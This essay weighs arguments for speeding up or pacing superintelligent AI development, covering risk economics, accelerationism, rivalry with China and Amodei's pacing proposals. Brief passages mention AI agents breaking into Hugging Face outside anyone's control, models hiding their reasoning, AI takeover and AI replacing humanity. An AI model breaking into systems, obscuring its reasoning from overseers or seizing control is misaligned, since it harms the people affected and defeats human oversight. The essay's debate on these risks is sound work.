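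Spending money on safety is another option. Jones estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. If AI brings that risk over the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to remove it could be justified, provided the spending works. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion for the United States, even if future generations are given no weight.

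One of Jones's results seems to show that people who care about future generations should accept more risk from AI. When he discounts the future much less, the risk he finds acceptable in exchange for infinite wealth and longer lives rises from about 30% to 91%. This happens because he keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and launching AI adds an enormous number of people. In a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%. But both calculations compare launching only with never launching, and someone who cares about the distant future would want to know about launching later.

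### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that preventing extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Stars are burning energy that could support life, and he estimated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. But even a long delay would lose only a small fraction of all the lives that extinction would prevent.

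If humanity's future could last a billion years, each about equally good, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of its value. An extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose 1% on average, as much as a ten-million-year delay. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the world as possible, should make reducing existential risk their first priority.

Counting future generations reverses the case for haste. In Bostrom's 2026 model, people alive now should launch when the risk is 10% and another year of safety work would lower it to 9%. On the impersonal view they should wait, because that year of work would do ten million times as much good as the delay would do harm.

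They shouldn't wait for millions of years, though. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, it drops from 10% to one in a hundred million after about 150 years. Another year of work would then save only about a billionth of the future's value, and another year of delay would lose as much. If other dangers add a 0.1% yearly risk, as in Binder's example, the wait should end after about 22 years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes more generally that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if AI is more dangerous than everything else combined, and to raise it otherwise.

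Not everyone thinks people who never exist lose anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about making people happy, and that this doesn't include creating more happy people. But even a little concern for future people can outweigh the harm of a short delay. At today's birth rate of about 130 million a year, 130 million billion people would be born over the next billion years. A percentage point of extinction risk would prevent 1.3 million billion of those births on average. Even if each counts for only a millionth of a present life, that loss equals 1.3 billion present lives, compared with the 62 million people who die during a year's delay. The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that humanity would otherwise last a billion years.

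### Can faster growth shorten the danger?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who care about the distant future should often want technology to advance faster. They start with state risk, where the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. If humanity must pass through a dangerous stretch of development to reach a safe one, moving twice as fast halves the time it spends at each dangerous level. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, crossing the stretch in fifty years instead of a century cuts the total risk from 9.5% to 4.9%.

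Stopping would be the worst choice in this model, because a danger that stays constant eventually kills everyone. Going back would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. It might be safer for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

All this assumes that a safe period can be reached. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it could be, because poor societies accept dangerous technology when they badly need what it produces, while rich ones can afford to give up some consumption for protection. Danger would then rise at first and fall later, as pollution does in some developing countries, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. There is some evidence that societies behave this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise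 in research on alternative energy may be an example.

In their illustrative simulation, existential risk is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology and wealth would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Their argument is much weaker for transition risk, which is the kind that matters most for launching superintelligence. If each new technology carries a fixed danger, developing technologies twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Jones's AI model works this way. If doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk, because people have less time to notice mistakes, the total risk doubles. That seems plausible for AI, since testing each generation is slow compared with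 how fast the next one arrives.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same distinction to AI. Slowing down does not change the danger of each new step unless safety researchers use the time well, and it exposes the world for longer to dangerous systems already in use.

The simple version of the growth argument also requires every technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and humanity's chance of survival falls to zero. Their more hopeful results assume that governments sensibly balance consumption against safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an EA Forum discussion of an earlier draft, a commenter quoted Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. Rival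 countries and companies decide separately, and each may prefer to let the others pay for safety.

In the newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the paper, this means that slowing technology down usually makes civilisation less safe. But the commentary also quotes a passage from the paper saying that faster growth can increase transition risk. The paper is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but a poor one against delaying one especially dangerous technology while medicine, vaccines and the rest of the economy keep advancing.

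### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the assumption that extinction would deprive humanity of a billion years. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who think extinction is likely should put a lower value on preventing it, unless they also expect the danger to pass.

Suppose that every century is worth v and carries the same extinction risk, r. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the centuries that humanity can expect to survive gives the future a value of

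V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, so that it falls from r to (1 − f)r, but leave later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets this century and the future after it, which together are worth v + V = v/r. The gain is therefore

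f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because a higher risk also lowers the expected value of the future. Halving a 20% risk lowers it by ten percentage points, but the future it protects is worth only five centuries. Halving a 2% risk lowers it by one point, but that future is worth fifty. Removing this century's risk completely gains no more than the value of one century.

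If existential risk stays at 20% per century forever, reducing it by one percentage point this century is worth five years of civilisation. Bostrom's estimate in *Astronomical Waste* was ten million years.

Thorstad checks whether the argument still fails if the future is better than the present. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in present-day centuries. The tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as this one under linear growth and a hundred times as valuable under quadratic growth.

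| Risk in every century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |
| 0.02% | 0.1 | 500 | 5 million |

Growth makes a huge difference only if the risk is low. Permanent safety measures also help less than one might expect. Without growth, cutting the risk in every century from 20% to 18% adds only five-ninths of the value of one century.

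People who think the risk of extinction is high now, but still expect humanity to have an enormous future, have to believe in what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a period of high danger followed by very low danger. Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each century afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point then adds a hundred centuries to humanity's expected future. If the risk stays at 20% for five centuries, the same reduction adds about 41, because humanity may not survive the other four. If it stays at 20% for twenty centuries, the reduction adds only about one and a half.

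Thorstad thinks there is little evidence that the danger will fall so far. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue from their Kuznets curve that it could, but even they find that survival is possible only if risk aversion is high enough and policy is good. Superintelligence might itself end the time of perils, though the expert panel of 2026 did not seem to expect rapid progress in AI to reduce other dangers much. The later danger would also have to be tiny, because if the risk were 1% per century after this one, removing one percentage point of risk today would be worth only a single century.

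Thorstad's argument is a serious problem for anyone who justifies a long delay by pointing to trillions of future people. It does less to help the case for haste, because that case is also weaker if superintelligence would not make the world safe. A century in which eight billion people live out their lives is still worth a great deal. But the argument reduces the value of safety from astronomical to ordinary, so safety has to compete with curing diseases and reducing poverty.

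### Would it matter if AI replaced us?

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, accepts that utilitarians should care about the distant future but denies that this gives them a reason to delay AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty planet, but AI that did so might build a civilisation across the galaxy. If its members could be happy, a utilitarian who counts all minds equally should not prefer human ones. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a non-utilitarian preference for the human species.

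Barnett still thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people who died. So the question again depends on the interests of people alive now, who might live much longer because of AI. He thinks delay makes sense for them if extinction is more likely than not, but speeding up makes more sense if the risk is below about 15%.

The word "extinction" can hide a large assumption about what counts as humanity. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, which would include AI. By that definition, AI could kill every human being without causing humanity's extinction. Two people may therefore agree that humanity must survive even though one of them would accept machines as the only survivors.

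The further conclusion that we should hurry is less well supported. AI systems might feel nothing, or might fill the galaxy with something that neither humans nor utilitarians would value. Barnett answers that AI civilisation could equally well turn out better than ours, and that nobody should assume it would be worse without evidence. Commenters on his essay replied that he had misplaced the burden of proof, because humans care about many things besides happiness and AI would probably not care about the same ones.

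Even if the uncertainty is as balanced as Barnett thinks, it favours waiting. People who survive can study whether machines are conscious and create AI successors later, but an AI that has killed everyone is unlikely to bring humans back. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a century spent finding out would use up a ten-millionth of a billion-year future. Barnett thinks the main risk of waiting is that prejudice might lead humans to refuse to create better successors.

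People who don't share the utilitarian view have other reasons to care. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end humanity's future.

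Others think extinction is bad only because of what it does to the people who live through it. On this view, nothing bad would happen if AI persuaded everyone, honestly and without pressure, to stop having children, and humanity died out peacefully over the next 120 years. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", though his objection might have been weaker if happy machines took our place.

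Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, gives a reason to want humanity to survive even if happy machines could replace us. He argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, and much of what people value, such as songs, friendships and family jokes, lasts only as long as people do. A few philosophers, such as David Benatar, believe it would be better if there were no more humans, because life contains so much suffering. But Benatar wants people to stop having children, not to die early. Scheffler and Benatar could disagree about a peaceful handover to machines and still agree that it would be terrible for an AI to kill eight billion people, however well the AI lived afterwards.

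## Accelerationist arguments about progress, rivals and lost chances

Most people who want AI to advance quickly have never calculated how much risk they would accept. Some trust technology because it has served people well so far. Others fear that a dictatorship will build superintelligence if democracies hesitate, or that the current heavy investment in AI won't resume if it stops.

### Progress as a moral good

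*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is the best-known moral case for speed. Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and now invests in AI through his venture capital firm. He argues that economies grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving technology, and that only technology can sustain growth for long because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited. Without growth, he thinks, people fight over a fixed amount of wealth and societies decay. He therefore favours accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

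The manifesto has better arguments than its tone suggests. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create and everyone else gets the rest. He also borrows Friedrich Hayek's point that central planners can't run an economy well, because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. An office that tried to set the right speed for AI would have the same problem. His best example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by the year 2000, but the United States has fewer than a hundred today and burned a great deal of coal instead. Excessive caution did harm that hardly anyone noticed, because nobody can name the people whom cleaner air would have saved.

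But unlike a nuclear plant, an AI can pursue goals. People who fear losing control of AI doubt Andreessen's claim that "all the machines work for us", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were not working for anyone at the time. A company that collects Nordhaus's 2% of the benefits of its product may bear an even smaller share of the harm if the product kills people who never bought it. Markets correct a bad seller when its customers go elsewhere, so they can't correct a mistake that kills everyone. And a country can delay one dangerous technology while the rest of its economy keeps growing.

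Andreessen's harshest claim is that when people die because AI was slowed down, their deaths are "a form of murder". Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, replied by asking who was trying to slow AI in science and medicine. That was a good answer in 2023, but it is weaker now because the general models that people want to slow down also do scientific research, so slowing them would probably delay some cures. Still, causing that delay would not necessarily be murder, just as a regulator who holds back an untested drug may be making a terrible mistake without being a murderer.

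Much of the manifesto's language comes from effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement that started on Twitter in 2022. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* points out that Andreessen links to two of its anonymous leaders and shares their picture of a battle between good accelerationists and evil "decels". One founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argues from thermodynamics that matter with energy flowing through it tends to organise itself to capture and use more energy. He sees life, markets and intelligence as products of this tendency, and concludes that a civilisation should keep using more energy and that one that refuses will lose out to others.

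Even if the physics is right, it doesn't show that the tendency is good, since forest fires and cancers also capture energy and spread. The movement's founders wrote early on that they had no particular allegiance to biological life, so their theory gives people no reason to object if machines replace them. Andreessen, by contrast, says the combination of technology and markets may be "the most pro-human thing there is".

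He has not retreated since. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, May 2026), he argued that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive. In June he told Girishankar, in CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation and a shortage of infrastructure. He also has more influence than he did in 2023. According to *Beyond P(doom)*, he now advises President Trump as a member of his science and technology council. In *The State of American AI Policy* (2025), Casado, Midha and Torenberg, partners at his firm, had already welcomed Washington's shift from "pause AI" to "win the AI race".

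Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, finds it odd that people who want AI to go fast describe a future that is very fast by historical standards but much slower than the one their opponents fear. Andreessen seems to be an example. In Malice and Andreessen (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*, he predicts that AI will expand what people can do rather than replace them. His optimism is reasonable if AI remains a tool, but he says much less about why it would remain one after surpassing people at nearly everything.

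### If a dictatorship gets there first

Andreessen said in 2023 that his talks with officials changed once China came up (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). People who are much more worried about AI than he is also find the argument from rivals persuasive. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, wrote in November 2026 that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A dictator with superintelligence might never lose power, at home or abroad. Democracies can't stop this by setting a good example, but a lead would at least let them choose how carefully to proceed.

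How much slower they could go depends on the size of that lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and drop to half speed, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese catch up after a year. By then the Americans have made six months' worth of progress in twelve months, so they have gained six months for safety work. In general, if the leader slows to a fraction s of its rival's speed, its lead of L months lasts for

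L / (1 − s) months

A country that slows down alone gains exactly L months of extra time, the length of its lead, whatever speed it chooses. It can't gain more without falling behind.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making superintelligence safe requires many years of slower progress, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. On this view, hurrying doesn't solve the problem either, because a country that wins by a few months still has to launch a system it doesn't know how to align.

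The argument also assumes that superintelligence would serve the state that built it. If nobody can align it, a dictator who wins the race would lose control of it, as anyone else would. Suppose democracies are sure to launch first if they hurry. If they slow down, they have a 20% chance of losing to a dictatorship, whose launch would carry the same risk of killing everyone as a hurried democratic launch. The table shows how low the democracies must bring their own risk for slowing down to be worthwhile, depending on how good the future under the dictatorship would be compared with a democratic one.

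| Risk if democracies hurry | Dictatorship's future is worthless | Half as good | 90% as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 44% | 49% |
| 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 79.5% |

(If permanent dictatorship would be *worse* than extinction, the risk has to fall further than the table shows.)

At a risk of 20%, the case for hurrying is strong if the dictatorship would be dreadful. At 80%, slowing down is justified if it cuts the risk by just over five percentage points, even if life under the dictatorship would be worth nothing. So people who seem to disagree about China may instead disagree about how hard alignment is.

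The example also assumes that the dictatorship would not slow down, which may be wrong. In the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says it is hard to call this a race, because the United States and China have very different goals for AI. Followers can also learn from a leader's published methods, copy its models' answers or steal the models, so they may slow down if the leader does. However, Beijing denounced Amodei's September call for a slower pace as fearmongering. Rejecting an American executive's plan is different from rejecting a treaty that binds both sides, but it is not an encouraging sign.

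Lifland wants the United States to pause soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insists on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, likewise defends a pause by a single company that ends if others don't follow. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, is more wary of stopping alone. If there is no global pause, he would have the most safety-minded companies keep their lead until the last moment and then use all of it for alignment. All three take rivals into account, and none concludes that companies should develop AI as fast as they can. The argument from rivals gives a country good reason not to fall behind, but much weaker reason to hurry if it is already ahead.

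### Would a pause waste the best chance?

A newer argument for speed is that the chance to build superintelligence may be lost. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on LessWrong on November 30, 2026, wolajacy (2026) argued that only Moore's law (the long-run fall in the price of computing) and growing investment drive AI progress. Investment drives most of the progress in the short run, but it depends on debt and the mood of the market. Investors scare easily, as they did in November over the troubles of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. A pause would therefore probably cause an "AI winter", a collapse in funding that would leave only Moore's law to drive progress. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than taking even a moderate existential risk.

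People have given up working technologies before. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and no supersonic airliner has carried passengers since 2003, because the money and the political will ran out. If AI is like these technologies, a pause that a government orders for two years may last forty.

Moore's law alone would still increase computing power a great deal, though. The computing power used in the largest training runs has recently grown 4.5-fold a year, a rate that increases it a hundredfold in about three years. If spending stayed flat and each dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the same increase would take about 13 years. If investors also withdrew nine-tenths of their money for good, it would take about 20. Twenty years may be as bad as never for a seventy-year-old hoping for a cure, but for humanity as a whole it would be a delay.

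wolajacy's list of forces also leaves out better training methods. Researchers would still know these after a crash, and they could go on improving them cheaply. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and both times some researchers kept working until the money returned. After the dot-com crash of 2000, technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value, but the internet kept growing. AI resembles the internet more than it resembles the Moon landings, since it has customers who pay for it and would presumably still want it after a pause.

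In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is a low risk that AI development, once stopped, would not restart for an extremely long time. Grace compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it.

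Grace's comparison is funny and mostly right, but a low risk can still matter. Suppose launching now has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe and a pause would cut that to 10%. If a future without superintelligence would be worth nothing, the pause is worthwhile only when the chance of never restarting is below 11%. If that future would be half as good as one with superintelligence, the limit rises to 25%. The argument from wolajacy therefore depends on both a fairly high chance of permanent stagnation and a bleak view of life without superintelligence.

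The boom could also end without a pause, as the economist John Quiggin explains in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). As AI gets cheaper, people use more of it, but companies' revenue grows only if use rises faster than prices fall. If the price drops by nine-tenths, use has to grow more than tenfold for revenue to rise. Otherwise most of the money invested in data centres will be lost and construction will stop. Quiggin currently finds this outcome slightly more plausible than one in which AI takes over the economy, though he admits that nobody can tell. If he is right, hurrying to keep investors happy may work only briefly.

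The same financial pressure can be a reason to slow down. *We Should Slow Down*, a researcher's blog post from August 2026, warns that fierce competition and debts give the leading companies reason to rush even if society can't keep up. If pausing to check the product would end the investment boom, continued investment is poor evidence that the product is ready.

Yudkowsky was an accelerationist for several years, until he decided that greater intelligence would not automatically bring alignment. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he and Soares write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds. But they deny that the only options are to build them now or never, and they write that if people rush, "we get nothing, and worse than nothing".

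wolajacy's argument also applies better to a full stop than to a gentler slowdown. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, agrees that halting AI and resuming later from a worse position looks like a blunder. But he distinguishes this from pacing, in which governments or companies let AI advance faster when they are comfortable with the safeguards and slower when they aren't. Investors can put up with slow growth more easily than with none.

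### Accelerating defence

Some people share the accelerationists' love of technology without wanting to speed up all of it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He proposed "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. Some inventions make it easier to attack people, and others to protect them. Even if people eventually invent everything, the order matters, because a vaccine is far more useful before a pandemic than after it.

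Buterin wants to speed up technologies such as better indoor air filters, early detection of outbreaks, and software that can be proven free of certain flaws. He likes defences that don't require a powerful government. Switzerland's mountains, for example, helped its people keep their independence and local self-rule. Recent progress in AI may help with part of this, since systems that write computer-checkable proofs should make provably secure software cheaper.

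However, defence is often hard to tell from attack. A model that finds software flaws for programmers to fix can find the same flaws for a hacker. Defences also take time to install. Refitting the world's buildings with air filters would take decades, while a company can release a new model in an afternoon. And none of these measures would do much against a misaligned superintelligence that people had already put in charge of their computers. Buterin takes this seriously, and in 2025 he added that he would favour a way to cut the world's computing power for a year or two if stronger measures proved necessary.

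### Going slower to arrive sooner

The writer Venkatesh Rao supports a slower pace for an accelerationist reason, which he sums up in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The slogan adapts a military saying about not fumbling under pressure. Rao is not a pessimist. In *Cognitive Mercantilism* (2026), he compares panic about AI with the old belief that one country could get richer only by taking wealth from another. People gave up that belief when they discovered that wealth could be created, and he sees close parallels with AI.

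Going slower could save time. A project that runs steadily at nine-tenths of full speed for ten years makes nine years' worth of progress, while one that runs at full speed but loses two of those years to a shutdown after an accident makes only eight. *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* (2026) quotes the writer Stewart Brand on a related danger. Brand thinks a durable society lets commerce move quickly and government and culture move slowly, and that it gets into trouble when one of them forces its pace on the others.

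Nuclear power, Andreessen's own example, partly supports Rao. Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. But American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, partly because of rising costs, so accidents don't explain the whole decline. Accelerationists can also reasonably reply that temporary limits tend to become permanent, because officials are blamed for disasters they allow but seldom for inventions they prevent. Rao's case is strongest for accidents that frighten people without killing everyone. It is weaker for a system that works smoothly until it is powerful enough to take over, unless people use the extra time to discover its goals.

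### Ben Goertzel and the "right hands"

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", objects to the people who would control the pace of AI development. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), he grants that developers are proceeding without adequate care and that the risks are real, but he thinks sincere worry has become mixed with self-interest and elitism. He rejects the idea that AI will be safe in the right hands, since any person, company or country can become grandiose when it has to fight others for limited resources, and he says this has happened to him more than once.

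If nobody can be trusted to control advanced AI alone, it makes sense to spread the power. Goertzel has argued for years that advanced AI should be open and decentralised, and in 2017 he co-founded SingularityNET, a network where many developers can offer AI services without one company owning the platform. Outsiders can inspect open systems for hidden loyalties, and nobody can cut off a critic's access to them. A would-be dictator would also face opponents with equally good AI.

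But open models also give power to the people most likely to misuse it, and nobody can recall a model once it is public. If a thousand groups each had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them did so within a year would be 63%. Decentralisation also creates more competitors, and Goertzel's own theory is that competition for limited resources pushes people and institutions towards evil. His proposal is most attractive for systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, where a tyrant's monopoly is the greater danger. Publishing a system that could help a single user kill millions would be at least as irreversible as anything Amodei or Xi Jinping might do with it.

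## Whether slowing down would make the transition safer

Whether a slowdown makes the transition safer depends on how much time people gain and what they do with it.

### What Amodei would do with the time

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Amodei writes in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense then, because nobody could say what they would do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are a "gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even a year or two before AI reaches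 critical levels of ability and spent that time on alignment.

This is plausible, since AISI learned a good deal by replaying attacks by Mythos 5 that no 2023 model could have carried out. But a pause in 2023 could have helped with work that needs no advanced model, such as drafting laws or designing inspections of data centres. A year of studying advanced models will also teach researchers much less if the models stop reasoning in words that people can follow. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, researchers at Google DeepMind, see a worrying decline in how openly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows its reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

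Amodei wants developers to take long enough to align and safeguard each model, without halting training, and he proposes three steps. Each leading company would admit permanent outside evaluators to verify any promise to slow down. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some such agreements raise legal problems. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can check compliance. Anthropic immediately promised to admit the evaluators.

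In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They turned to the government because a company that slows down alone loses customers to the rest, even though all the companies might be better off if they all slowed down. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma.

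Amodei's rivals welcomed the essay. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk also agreed (Wheatley, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis thought that the "direction is correct" but that the details needed refining (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). But he was wary of laws, and told the Wall Street Journal in October that regulating something nobody fully understands yet almost guarantees the wrong rules, which do more harm than having none (程, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed any slowdown and advised people to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

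President Trump was dismissive, complaining of "very negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Hopkins 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed*). His administration had argued that international rules would hobble the United States against China, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. But Axios reported in July that fear of cyberattacks had already pushed officials to improvise controls twice that summer, first on models from Anthropic and then on models from OpenAI.

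### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a leading model or to use it internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
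- Independent evaluators would work inside every leading company.
- A speed limit would keep AI from designing its own successors without human involvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future ones.
- The government would pace the frontier. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match.

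He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he thinks obeying the rules should not protect a careless company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points.

Anthropic has taken some steps to slow down without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and to improve the new model's alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

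The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland, who reports the figure, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods while the training run is delayed, and the run can use whatever they find.

The 14-day wait would achieve more if it applied to every new model from now on. Lifland expects that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are all medians with wide uncertainty. Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so each day of waiting delays their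 progress by much less than a day.

Olle Häggström was nearly speechless at the 14-day wait for each generation of Claude. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only twelve weeks.

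Judging the training delay by the estimate of two to three days is a little unfair, since Amodei wanted the delay mainly for security and alignment. A thief who copied a poorly protected model could wipe out the American lead overnight. But Amodei himself says alignment researchers need an extra year or two, and none of his proposals so far would provide close to that much time, except perhaps the power to block models. Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because no other belief would justify racing at the front to set an example.

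### When a pause lowers the risk and when it raises it

How much time is enough depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out the consequences of different rates. The model covers one AI company, from the point when AI can do all of its programming to the point when AI surpasses top experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company's computing power doubles every six months. Half of it goes into making AI more capable, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers.

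The danger in any month combines state risk and transition risk:

monthly hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state risk of keeping the current system in use for a month, k is the transition risk of each unit of progress towards a stronger system, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The danger from the current system and all later ones halves each time S grows by about 0.69.

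If the company goes at half speed, it faces state risk for twice as long, while the transition risk stays the same. Gan takes a 75% risk of losing control at full speed from the AI Futures Project and assumes that the two sources contribute equally. Going at half speed would raise the risk to 87.5% if researchers learned nothing from the extra months.

As with the timing of a launch in Binder's model, a pause helps only while safety work reduces transition risk by more than waiting adds in state risk. Suppose the advances still to come carry a 20% risk, and existing systems carry a risk of 0.5% a month. If a month of safety work cuts the 20% risk to 19%, pausing for that month raises the chance of getting through safely from 80% to 80.6%. If it cuts the risk only to 19.8%, the chance falls to 79.8%.

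A lot depends on what the company does with the computers that a pause frees. The table uses Gan's assumptions about how computing power affects safety research.

| Use of computing power | Share for safety research | Time to halve the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 8 months |
| Pause, with everything serving customers | 0% | 16 months |
| Pause, with capability research switched to safety | 55% | 3.7 months |
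| Pause, with everything on safety | 100% | 2.9 months |

The AI Futures Project's options include a pause in which the company just sells more AI services. Such a pause would make safety research half as fast as it is during the race. Gan assumes that extra computers help less and less, so putting twenty times as much computing power into safety makes the research less than three times as fast.

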